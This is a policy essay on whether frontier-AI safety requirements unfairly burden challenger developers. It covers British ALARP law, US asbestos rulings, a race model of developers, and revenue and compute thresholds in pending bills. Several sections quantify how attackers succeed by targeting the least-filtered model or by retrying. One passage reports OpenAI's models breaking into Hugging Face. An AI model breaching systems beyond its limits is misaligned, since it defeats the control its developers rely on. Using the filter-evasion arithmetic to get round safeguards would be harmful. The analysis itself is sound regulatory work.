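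The car case is therefore weak evidence about safeguard requirements, but it is relevant to the antitrust waiver that Amodei has requested. It understates the concern in one respect, because carmakers were making agreements with their own dealers, whereas the AI companies would be making agreements with each other, which competition authorities usually consider more dangerous. Both of Gomez's examples are good reasons to limit official privileges and publish the conditions for obtaining them, but neither tests whether a demanding safety standard, open to anyone who meets it, reduces entry.

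### What carries over to AI

The cement study suggests that a modest increase in the cost of entry can affect entry even when it is already expensive, but Ryan's estimate of 22% would be a large increase for AI. For a challenger that spends $3 billion a year on training and chips, it would add $660 million a year, about five times the earlier estimate for 250 safety and security staff. The comparison is rough because the cement figure is a one-off cost and the AI figure is annual. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that safeguards would deter a well-funded challenger, though a lab with low training costs could face an increase much larger than 22%.

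If certification did cause the whole increase that Ryan estimated, most of the burden came from something nobody had budgeted for. The equivalent in AI could be the risk that a developer spends $1 billion on a model and then cannot release it for months because a regulator is not satisfied with its safeguards.

Each missing entrant matters more in AI because there are so few firms. When thousands of app developers give up, users still have millions of apps, but if one of five serious AI developers gives up, customers lose a fifth of their options and the remaining four may find it easier to keep prices high. As with apps, nobody can reliably predict which newcomer will train models more cheaply or build a better product, so a rule that deters apparently weak entrants could also deter a future leader.

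Cement buyers depend on nearby plants, while AI customers can use a model from another continent. An AI challenger that stays out of one country because of its rules can grow elsewhere and enter later. A national rule therefore protects leading AI companies less than it protects established cement producers, unless most large markets adopt similar rules or the rule applies in the challenger's home market.

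The biggest difference may be that AI models can be copied. A challenger can avoid most of the cost of training by adapting another company's open-weight model, so the required safeguards make up a much larger share of its entry costs. A $15 million filter, the earlier estimate for Anthropic's system, adds 1.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 75% to the cost of one adapted for $20 million. As copying gets easier, training costs protect the leaders less, and regulation could become the more important barrier for such challengers if the rule covers them.

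Copying also limits the damage when a challenger leaves the market. People can keep using an open-weight model after its developer has gone, although without updates, whereas a cement plant's output ends when it closes. Other developers can also copy published safeguards, such as the design of Anthropic's filter, but a cement company could not reduce the cost of certifying a new plant by reading about another one.

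Testing this directly in AI will be difficult because there are so few firms. Suppose one new developer reaches the frontier each year on average, and a rule halves that rate. After ten years, researchers would expect to count five entrants instead of ten. But even if the rule had no effect, they would have about a 7% chance of counting five or fewer, assuming that developers arrive independently. Ten years is also a long time in AI, and changes in chip prices or investors' enthusiasm could easily affect entry more than the rule does. Interviews with founders and investors about projects they abandoned, like the survey of German app developers, could produce useful evidence much sooner.

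## Whether duties to prevent catastrophe should yield to competition concerns

The objection's fifth premise is that lawmakers should weaken or drop a leading-practice requirement because it harms competition. The most common version of this argument is that a developer should be excused from a safeguard it cannot afford. British and Australian safety regulators reject that argument, and an American court accepted that some firms would fail. But British regulators also do not require every firm to match the best-protected one regardless of cost, and the American court suggested allowing more time when only a few leading firms could comply. The argument for yielding to competition concerns is strongest where losing competitors would itself make a catastrophe more likely.

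### The case against an ability-to-pay exception

The reply to the fifth premise has four steps:

1. The people whom an AI-enabled catastrophe would kill have not agreed to run the risk.
2. They lose as much if the model came from a small developer as if it came from a leader.
3. A developer's duty to protect them therefore does not depend on its size or wealth.
4. A developer that cannot afford to meet this duty should not build the dangerous system.

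The first step is to separate bystanders from customers. A company that buys access to a model can read the terms and go elsewhere, but a commuter who catches an engineered virus had no say in the risk. An objector can answer that nobody asks every bystander's permission for power stations or road traffic either. Societies do tolerate such risks for the benefits, but with conditions. *Journey to ALARP* (2019), a set of training slides from Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes the usual British scheme. Regulators rule out the worst risks in all but exceptional cases, and tolerate lesser ones only if the operator keeps reducing them where it reasonably can. The lack of consent is a good reason to demand precautions, but it doesn't settle how much a developer must spend on them.

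The second step is right about the size of the harm but not always about its probability. If a dangerous fault appears once in a billion conversations, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's traffic will trigger it a hundredth as often. That developer could fairly ask for a lighter duty because it creates less risk, which is a different argument from saying it can't afford to comply. Deliberate misuse doesn't follow this pattern, since even one terrorist among a developer's few customers can cause a disaster.

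The last two steps depend on what the duty includes. If a model is too dangerous to release without a $100 million security programme, a developer that can't afford the programme has no right to release the model. But if the programme removes only a tiny part of the risk, a developer that goes without it may still have done enough. The reply therefore rules out inability to pay as an excuse, but a developer can still argue that a safeguard isn't worth its cost.

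### Why one weak model matters so much

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models. Four stop 95% of misuse attempts and the fifth stops 50%. An attacker who picks a model at random succeeds 14% of the time, but one who knows which model has the weakest safeguards and can use it succeeds 50% of the time, however good the other four developers' safeguards are.

| Situation | Attacker picks at random | Attacker picks the weakest |
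|---|---|---|
| Four models stop 95%, one stops 50% | 14% succeed | 50% succeed |
| The four improve to 99% | 11% | 50% |
| The fifth improves to 95% | 5% | 5% |
| All five stop 90% | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows why exempting one developer can be so dangerous. The four leaders could spend heavily on better filters without making a well-informed attacker's task any harder, while an ordinary improvement to the fifth developer's filters would cut the attacker's chances by nine-tenths. That improvement is no less valuable if the fifth developer is a struggling challenger.

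The bottom row shows that a common standard of 90% would protect the public far better than the original mixture, even though four of the five developers already exceed it. The example therefore supports a high minimum for everyone, but it doesn't show that the minimum has to match the best developer, as a leading-practice requirement would demand.

It also assumes three things. The models must be equally capable, because an attacker may prefer a strong model with a good filter to a weak one that answers everything but gets the chemistry wrong. The attacker must know which filter is weakest, which is plausible when people share successful attacks online. And the attacker must have access to the model with that filter, so a developer that sells only to vetted hospitals could have a poor filter without adding much risk.

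Thieves can also choose their target. If five companies hold equally capable models, someone who wants to steal one will try the company with the weakest security. Accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, are different because each developer adds its own risk to the total. A safeguard at one developer therefore helps even if the others do nothing.

### How British law compares cost with risk

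British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and was excused only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate.

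An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects a measure as soon as it costs more than it is worth. The British test is stricter because it requires the measure unless:

cost > D × benefit

D is the disproportion factor, and it grows with the risk. HSE has no fixed formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors have used as a starting point the figures the regulator gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

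UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views circulated by a pipeline operators' association, gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At £1.25 million for each death prevented, plus smaller sums for the injuries, removing the risk is worth £8,200. Multiplying that by 10 means the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

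That is a small sum for preventing 20 deaths because the explosion is so unlikely. The same calculation is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that each death prevented is worth £2 million, the value in the defence ministry's slides. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, preventing it is worth £2 million a year, and a developer might have to spend up to ten times that, or £20 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises to £200 million. A security programme costing £80 million a year would be excessive on the first estimate but required on the second, and nobody can say with confidence which estimate is closer.

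In Britain, this uncertainty counts against the firm that wants to be excused. According to UKOPA, a firm whose inputs could be wrong by a factor of three has a compelling case only if the cost is at least three times the limit or the firm used the most cautious values. In the example, the £80 million cost is four times the £20 million limit. If an attack could be ten times more likely than estimated, the developer would not have shown that the programme was excessive.

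This calculation does not include the developer's revenue, so the result is the same for a leader and a challenger that create the same risk. The result could differ if the challenger showed that its safeguard would prevent less harm, for instance because its model is too weak to help an attacker.

Under the checklist, a firm may also count business it loses because it has to shut down to install a safety measure, but if it earns the money later, it may count little more than the interest. A challenger whose model would sell just as well after a six-week delay could therefore count only a small cost. If a rival's newer model would take those customers during the delay, the challenger could count the lost sales.

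Cost hardly matters for the most serious dangers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, said that operators of factories that could have major accidents had to reduce intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". If a government judged that some AI models posed an intolerable risk, neither a leading developer nor a challenger could avoid the safeguards by arguing that they were too expensive.

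Lord Mance criticised the gross-disproportion test in his lead judgment in *Baker*, a case about workers' hearing loss, according to SHP, a health and safety magazine. HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, but says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

### What happens when a firm cannot pay

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that whether a firm can afford a measure "is not a legitimate factor in the assessment of costs". The stated reason is to give firms a level playing field, which is a competition argument against the moat objection. If a regulator excused firms that could not afford safety measures, careful firms would lose business to rivals that had saved money by leaving people in danger.

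The courts have taken the same line with a very small company. In *R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) Ltd*, a criminal appeal summarised by the law firm Thompsons, the company had 12 employees and a net profit of £30,000 a year. The court held that a company's size and finances do not change the standard of care, though they may reduce the fine. It added that some offences are so serious that the defendant "ought not to be in business". According to a law report in The Independent, small organisations without their own safety experts could ask the regulator for help.

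Australian guidance comes even closer to the fourth step of the reply. Mondaq's *What is reasonably practicable according to Safe Work Australia* reports the national body's advice that a business should stop an activity if it cannot afford the appropriate control. OHS Reps' *Ask Renata*, an advice column for workers' safety representatives, limits this advice to controls whose cost is not clearly out of proportion to the risk.

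British practice does not amount to a leading-practice requirement. HSE calls it a fallacy that a standard becomes compulsory once a few employers have adopted it. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until the regulator has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice, and a firm that voluntarily exceeded the legal standard may later return to the legal minimum. In the earlier example of five developers, B would not have to copy A's second model just because A was running it, and A could turn it off if it proved useless. British practice thus avoids the ratchet that a strict leading-practice rule would create, without exempting poor firms.

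Established firms do get one advantage. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn guide to major hazards, accepted that an existing plant might not need a measure that every new plant must have, because adding it later can cost much more. A similar rule would help leading AI developers with older models in service, though probably not for long, because they replace models much faster than chemical companies replace plants.

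British regulators can still consider competition when they write a rule. HSE says that, when deciding how to regulate, it may consider a wider range of factors than a firm does in managing its own risks, and it counts reduced choice for consumers and businesses among the possible costs. An official choosing a standard could therefore consider whether it would drive out a challenger, but once the standard is in force, the challenger cannot use its lack of money as a defence.

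### What the American asbestos case said

The closest passage in American law to the moat objection is in a 1974 case about asbestos. Inhaling asbestos dust had killed or disabled thousands of workers. The Secretary of Labor cut the permitted concentration from five fibres per millilitre of air to two, but gave employers about four years to comply. Trade unions sued, partly because they thought the government had no right to consider employers' costs in setting the deadline.

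Judge McGowan (1974) rejected that argument for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*. Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the court thought a prohibitively expensive standard was not feasible. But a standard could cut into profits and still be feasible, and the court saw nothing contrary to the law in the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its industry on safety and could not afford to catch up.

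The court then considered a standard whose demands "only a few leading firms could quickly achieve". The government might have to give such an industry more time, it said, so that the rule did not leave the market in fewer hands. A leading-practice requirement fits that description almost exactly on the day it takes effect, because the leaders already comply and nobody else does.

The passage supports the objection less than it may seem to. McGowan called it one of several "tentative examples", and the court did not decide the case on that basis. The remedy it mentions is a delay, after which every employer would still have to meet the two-fibre limit. The court also sent the four-year timetable back to the Secretary to reconsider, because some industries could apparently comply sooner and their workers should not face the danger needlessly.

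Delay is also a riskier remedy for AI than for asbestos. Asbestos harms people gradually, so four more years at the old limit meant some additional disease. A single AI-enabled attack could happen at any time during a delay, and several new generations of models could appear in four years. An extension of a few months would be easier to defend, especially if the developer did not release its most dangerous model in the meantime.

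The same court later reviewed a 1978 rule on airborne lead that both unions and companies had challenged. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, Judge Wright asked whether the cost would threaten the existence or competitive structure of a whole industry, and accepted that some marginal firms might not survive. An American regulator under this law must therefore consider competition, but a company cannot avoid a rule by showing that the rule would bankrupt it.

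These cases interpret one statute, and Congress can choose differently. A law on catastrophic AI risk could disregard cost, as the air-pollution minimums do, or expressly direct the regulator to avoid market concentration.

### How much the last improvement is worth

Objectors have a better argument when they question how much the strongest safeguard adds than when they point to the challenger's finances. In the example of five models, raising the weakest filter from 50% to 95% cuts a single attempt's chance of success by 45 percentage points. If the leader then reaches 99% and the rule makes everyone follow, the chance falls by only four more points. The second improvement could cost more than the first. HSE tells its staff that if further measures are clearly very expensive and would reduce the risk only marginally, the firm has probably done enough.

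Whether those four points are marginal depends on how often an attacker can try. The table assumes that each attempt is independent and that the developer never bans anyone.

| Attempts the filter stops | Success in 1 attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
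| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an attacker can try 100 times, raising the share of attempts a safeguard blocks from 50% to 95% barely lowers the attacker's chance of getting through at least once, while raising it from 95% to 99% cuts that chance by more than a third. An objector who calls the second improvement small is assuming that attackers give up quickly or that the developer stops them.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again, and a developer that notices suspicious requests can close the account. Suppose a challenger's filter blocks 95% of attempts, and the challenger closes an account after one blocked attempt and makes it hard to open another. An attacker would then succeed 5% of the time, compared with about 10% for an attacker who gets ten attempts against a filter that blocks 99%. A challenger might therefore match the leader's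 protection with an ordinary filter and good identity checks, and a rule requiring the leader's filter would waste the challenger's money.

This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic's best misuse filter was also its cheapest to run, so cost is a poor reason to settle for a weaker one. Protecting a challenger's model from the most capable governments could cost billions, and the benefit would depend on whether such a government wanted that model.

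### If models without safeguards remain available

Suppose the example included a sixth model, as capable as the others but free to download and unfiltered. An attacker who could run it would succeed every time, whatever the other five developers did. The requirement would still burden challengers but would no longer hinder that attacker. The EU's Code of Practice applies this reasoning to weight security.

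The argument is weaker if the free model is behind the frontier. If it takes six months to catch up, a filter on the leading models keeps each new dangerous ability away from most attackers for about that long. Software companies could use that time to repair the flaws that a new model can find, so the delay might be very valuable against hacking. It would help less against biological weapons if a vaccine took years to develop. A regulator should ask what defenders can do before the free model catches up.

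A single poorly protected model can make useful safeguards on other models look useless. Suppose five developers each stop only 50% of attacks. If one improves its filter to stop 95%, attackers will use the other four models, so that developer can truthfully say its improvement would achieve nothing, and so can each of the others. But if all five improve together, attackers' success rate falls from 50% to 5%. A regulator that compares costs and benefits one developer at a time would wrongly excuse all five, so it has to judge the safeguard across the whole group.

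A national regulator can do this only for models within its reach. If the sixth model comes from abroad and is already on thousands of computers, no domestic rule can bring it into the group. The objection then holds for misuse filters on abilities the sixth model already has, but not for safeguards against a loss of control, because a free model elsewhere does not make B's own model less likely to escape.

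### Whether concentration makes a catastrophe more likely

If concentration is itself dangerous, the objection becomes a safety argument. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe effects in both directions. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable ones to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could, because training costs a great deal and each further use costs very little.

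If much of the economy relied on one or a few models, a single weakness could affect all of it at once, and the companies controlling those models could gain more influence over their regulators. But competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A company with few rivals may be able to give more weight to the harm its models could do.

Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies and requiring the leading models to meet standards for safety and other qualities. They see concentration as a reason for such standards, since a dominant company has less to fear from dissatisfied customers. Objectors who cite concentration as a reason to weaken safety rules draw nearly the opposite conclusion.

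Having more AI models can make a catastrophe either less or more likely. If each model has an independent 1% chance of containing a disastrous flaw and everyone relies on the same model, there is a 1% chance that everything fails together. With five models, the chance that all five are flawed is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 4.9%. Diversity therefore protects the public if a disaster requires every hospital and power company to lose its AI system at the same time, but increases the risk if one uncontrolled model is enough to cause a disaster. Diversity also helps less if developers train on similar data and copy each other's methods, because their models may then share the same flaws.

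### A model of the race between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model competitive pressure as a race among n teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

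A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team hates losing to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk from its own AI by x, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

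es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety, the maximum of 1. Four teams each choose 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%, and with five teams it rises to 60%. An extra competitor makes each team less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

The result changes if every team knows all the capabilities, because only the gap between the top two then matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less safety than s − Δ. The runner-up prefers to do so whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't go higher than that without being overtaken. If e is 0.5 and the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the leader's limit is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the runner-up left and the next team's capability was 0.5, the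 leader could choose 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%. If the fifth-placed team left instead, the risk would stay at 80%.

An additional competitor can slightly reduce the risk, rather than increase it, when each team knows only its own capability and there is little enmity between teams. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions without falling behind.

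If the law requires every team in the model to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster is at most 10%, however many teams compete. Competition is dangerous in this model mainly because teams are free to cut safety. An enforced standard limits those cuts directly, so a government does not need to reduce the number of developers. If the standard drives a few out anyway, that usually lowers the risk further, which counts against the moat objection.

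In the model, a rule that binds only one country's team can reduce the risk of disaster but leave that team worse off. Suppose the domestic leader has a capability of 1, its foreign rival has 0.8, and e is 0.5. Without a rule, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4. If domestic law requires 0.9, the rival can win with a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%, but the leader's payoff also falls, from 0.4 to 0.35, because it loses the race. This helps explain why a country might resist a rule that makes the world safer.

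In the model, any win without a disaster counts as a success, even if one company then controls an extremely powerful AI and nobody can hold it to account. That outcome is what most worries opponents of concentrated power. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, that the race has a single winner, and that no one misuses the technology. It is good evidence that competition can weaken voluntary safeguards, but it cannot show that a concentrated market is safe overall.

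### When a competition concern is also a safety concern

A competition concern is also a safety concern if losing a competitor would make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. Investors' losses when a challenger closes are commercial, as are higher prices and slower improvements in chatbots, unless those improvements would have helped prevent a disaster. Lawmakers should weigh commercial losses against a rule's benefits, but should not describe them as dangers to the public.

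Enforcement is the clearest example of a concern about both competition and safety. McGowan recalled an earlier case about car emissions, in which the court thought any of the three main American manufacturers could probably get the standard relaxed if it failed to comply, because each was so important to the economy. That company would then have had an advantage over rivals that had already fitted equipment that made their cars less efficient. Similarly, if hospitals and banks all depended on one AI developer, a regulator that found a serious flaw in its model might be afraid to suspend it unless a good alternative was available.

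How much this matters depends on how many suppliers remain. If five serious developers become four and one then has its model suspended, its customers can still turn to three others, but if two become one, a suspension leaves customers with no alternative. The safety case for preserving competition is therefore strongest when the market is close to a monopoly, and weak when one of many challengers complains that it cannot keep up.

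Leading companies' influence over the regulator is another legitimate safety concern. If only two companies understand frontier models, officials may have to rely on them to say what is safe. A challenger's engineers can dispute the leaders' claims and may also invent a cheaper safeguard, but only if the challenger has the necessary expertise and is willing to use it. Regulators should not assume that every small firm meets these conditions.

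A requirement's safety benefit has to outweigh the danger from reduced competition. Suppose a requirement would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe through misuse from 1% to 0.4%, while the loss of competitors would add 0.1 percentage points. The public would still be much safer with the requirement. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI. But anyone who objects because of market concentration has to argue that it would add more danger than the safeguards remove.

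Letting a challenger operate without adequate safeguards is also a poor way to get the safety benefits of competition. In the original example, exempting the fifth developer keeps a fifth supplier in the market, but it leaves an attacker with a 50% chance of success instead of 5%. A government that wants the fifth supplier for safety reasons has good reason to help it stop 95% of attacks.

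## Whether exemptions, tiers and cheaper ways to comply answer the objection

Exempting smaller developers largely answers the objection to reports and audits, which cost little compared with what a company has spent by the time it loses the exemption. Exemptions work less well for expensive safeguards. A challenger just above the threshold could still struggle to pay for them, and one just below it could release a dangerous model with little protection. Other changes to the requirements could make it cheaper to match the leaders' safeguards, but somebody would still have to pay for skilled security staff.

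### Which developers the thresholds cover

Most thresholds for frontier AI combine the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model with the developer's revenue or spending. Gluck shows that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same thresholds. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the rest apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

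Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in a June policy framework. The FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill, has two tiers above the basic duties. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

A hypothetical challenger has taken in $100 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over the past three years, in equal yearly amounts. It has just trained a model using slightly more than 10^26 operations.

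| Rule | Operations in training | Size of company | Does it apply to the challenger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, basic duties | Over 10^26 | Any | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | No |
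| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Over 10^26 | Any | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | No |

In California and New York, the challenger must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also protects employees who report dangers. But the California penalties that Gluck describes apply only to large developers, so the challenger risks little there if its report is late.

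The FRONTIER Act would require much more. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the challenger would have to register, pay a fee, publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from using its own models internally. The challenger would not need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

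By the earlier estimates, an audit costs about $1.4 million and the paperwork adds several hundred thousand dollars. A total of $2 million would be 0.5% of the $400 million the challenger spends each year, too little to drive it out of the market.

The penalties are a bigger problem for a small company. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day separately, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. That is nearly all of the challenger's annual revenue, while Anthropic takes in that much in about four hours. Anthropic's framework would instead scale penalties with revenue, and Congress could make the same change without weakening any safeguard.

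### Why similar companies can end up on different sides

The challenger falls outside Anthropic's proposed rules only because it spreads its spending evenly over the three years. If it had spent $80 million, $100 million and $1.02 billion, the total would be the same, but the last year would bring it under the rules. A company that saves up for one big training run could move in and out of coverage from year to year. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by adding up 36 months of spending.

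The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion. A developer that had spent $980 million could therefore become "large" by spending another $20 million on protecting its weights. The extra duties are cheap enough that few companies would skimp on security to avoid them, but there is no good reason to count this spending.

Computing thresholds are also hard to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives examples of computing that may or may not count, including a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, and the generation of artificial training data. If neither counts, a developer could stay below 10^26 by rearranging how it trains. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies based on their spending, and offer $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold.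 They argue that a high threshold of this kind would spare startups and reduce the pressure towards concentration.

David Sacks, who has since left his post as White House AI adviser, argues that the lower computing threshold Anthropic favours, 10^25 operations, is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would therefore burden smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). This argument leaves out the other half of the test in Anthropic's framework, which concerns revenue and research spending. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations.

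Sacks has a better point about the future. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill also combines a 10^25 threshold with a $500 million revenue test. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". "Most" is probably an exaggeration, but many more companies will pass 10^25 as computing gets cheaper, and many more will pass $500 million as AI sales grow. Anthropic's June framework adjusts the revenue figure only for inflation, so it relies on a yearly review by a government agency to keep medium-sized companies out.

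The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no such exemption. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue, so it would apply to the challenger from the start.

### A burden that begins as the challenger grows

Critics point out that an exemption for small firms ends just as a firm becomes a serious competitor. How much this matters depends mainly on what the duties cost.

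Suppose a full leading-practice requirement applied above $500 million in revenue and cost $100 million a year plus 1% of revenue, as in the earlier example. A challenger that makes a 15% profit earns $75 million just below the threshold. Just above it, the same company loses $30 million. It would have to grow to $1.25 billion in revenue before its profit returned to $75 million:

0.15R − 0.01R − $100 million = $75 million, so R = $1.25 billion

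If the duties cost $2 million a year, profit would return to $75 million once revenue reached about $513 million. Although the threshold is the same in both cases, only the expensive requirement gives the company a strong reason to stop growing.

It also gives the challenger a reason to sell itself. A leader that already runs the $100 million programme could buy the challenger and protect its models for much less than the challenger would pay alone. The market could therefore become more concentrated even if no company went bankrupt. Competition authorities could block the purchase, but the challenger would still have to find the $100 million.

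The FRONTIER Act reduces this effect by reserving its most demanding duties for very large developers. The thresholds for that tier average about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. If a verifier's recommendations did lead to a $100 million programme, it would cost a company of that size about 6% of its revenue, or 3% of its AI spending. That would be a burden, but investors who had funded $10 billion of spending could probably fund it too.

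Lawmakers can still undermine a tier by adding an expensive duty to it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Isolating and monitoring test systems costs far more than publishing a framework. If these rules applied to the "large" tier, the imagined challenger would have to comply too.

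Developers also need time after crossing a threshold. The bill gives them at least 90 days, which is enough to write a framework and hire an auditor, but probably not to recruit dozens of security specialists. A company can anticipate crossing a spending threshold, though, so it can start earlier.

### Dangerous models from exempt developers

A high threshold leaves more developers outside the rules, and some of them may build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It probably fell well below the usual computing threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, so a model that is exempt because of its size could still be useful to an attacker.

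Their preferred threshold of $1 billion a year has a similar gap, because a lab that spends $50 million adapting a powerful open-weight model would fall far below it. The FRONTIER Act might cover such a lab, because its definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later modifications. But the Act applies to developers that have "trained" a frontier model, and it is unclear whether adapting someone else's model counts as training.

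Small frontier developers would not be wholly exempt from the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's revenue. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. This is a sensible backstop, but officials would have to discover the danger first, without regular audits from small developers. If a developer had already published the model's weights, an order could not retrieve the copies.

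The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would protect challengers from a leader that lobbies for wider coverage. But if better methods allowed developers to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law. Anthropic's framework is more flexible. It proposes a yearly review and suggests that a test of what models can do might eventually replace the computing threshold.

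Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a company falls under the rules only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look. A government could deal with this by requiring a basic outside test of every model above a fairly low computing threshold, and expensive safeguards only for models that fail it. If the test cost the same as the study estimated earlier, $400,000 before laboratory and supervision costs, our challenger could easily afford it. A startup with $5 million in funding might need help paying for it.

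Raising a revenue threshold spares more challengers but also exempts more models that are dangerous, so no single threshold can satisfy both groups of critics. Lawmakers do better to use a developer's size to decide who must file reports and pay for audits, and a model's capability to decide which developers need strong safeguards. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so exempting one as capable as the leaders' would undo much of the benefit. But capable challengers would then still have to pay for the safeguards, which are the expensive part of complying. An exemption therefore answers the objection's third premise, the loss of competitors, only for developers whose models are too weak to need the safeguards.

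### Accepting any safeguard that works as well

An equal-result rule would let a developer use any safeguard that protects the public as well as the leader's does. The first premise, that everyone has to match the most expensive safeguard, would no longer hold. The second would be weaker, because challengers could look for cheaper methods, such as an ordinary filter combined with strict identity checks.

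It is difficult to prove that two safeguards are equally good. Anthropic's best filter had about five serious vulnerabilities per million attempts. If N independent attacks on a rival filter all fail, a regulator can be 95% confident that the filter's true rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below five per million, testers would need 600,000 failed attacks in a row. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, that would take about 5,300 hours and, at $200 an hour, cost just over $1 million.

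Our challenger could pay for this test, but it would be unfair. A filter as good as Anthropic's would let through an average of three attacks in 600,000, so it would have only a 5% chance of stopping all of them. If the regulator instead allowed up to six successful attacks, an equally good filter would pass 97% of the time, but a filter with twice the vulnerability rate would still pass 61% of the time. A longer test would fail fewer good filters and pass fewer worse ones, but it would cost more. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, whereas real attackers learn from each other, so the actual result would be less certain.

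Officials can easily undermine a rule that lets developers use any safeguard that works as well as the leader's. If they approve a copy of the leader's filter in a week but take six months to assess anything else, most challengers will copy the leader. A deadline for decisions would help, and so would a published test that every developer, including the leader, must take.

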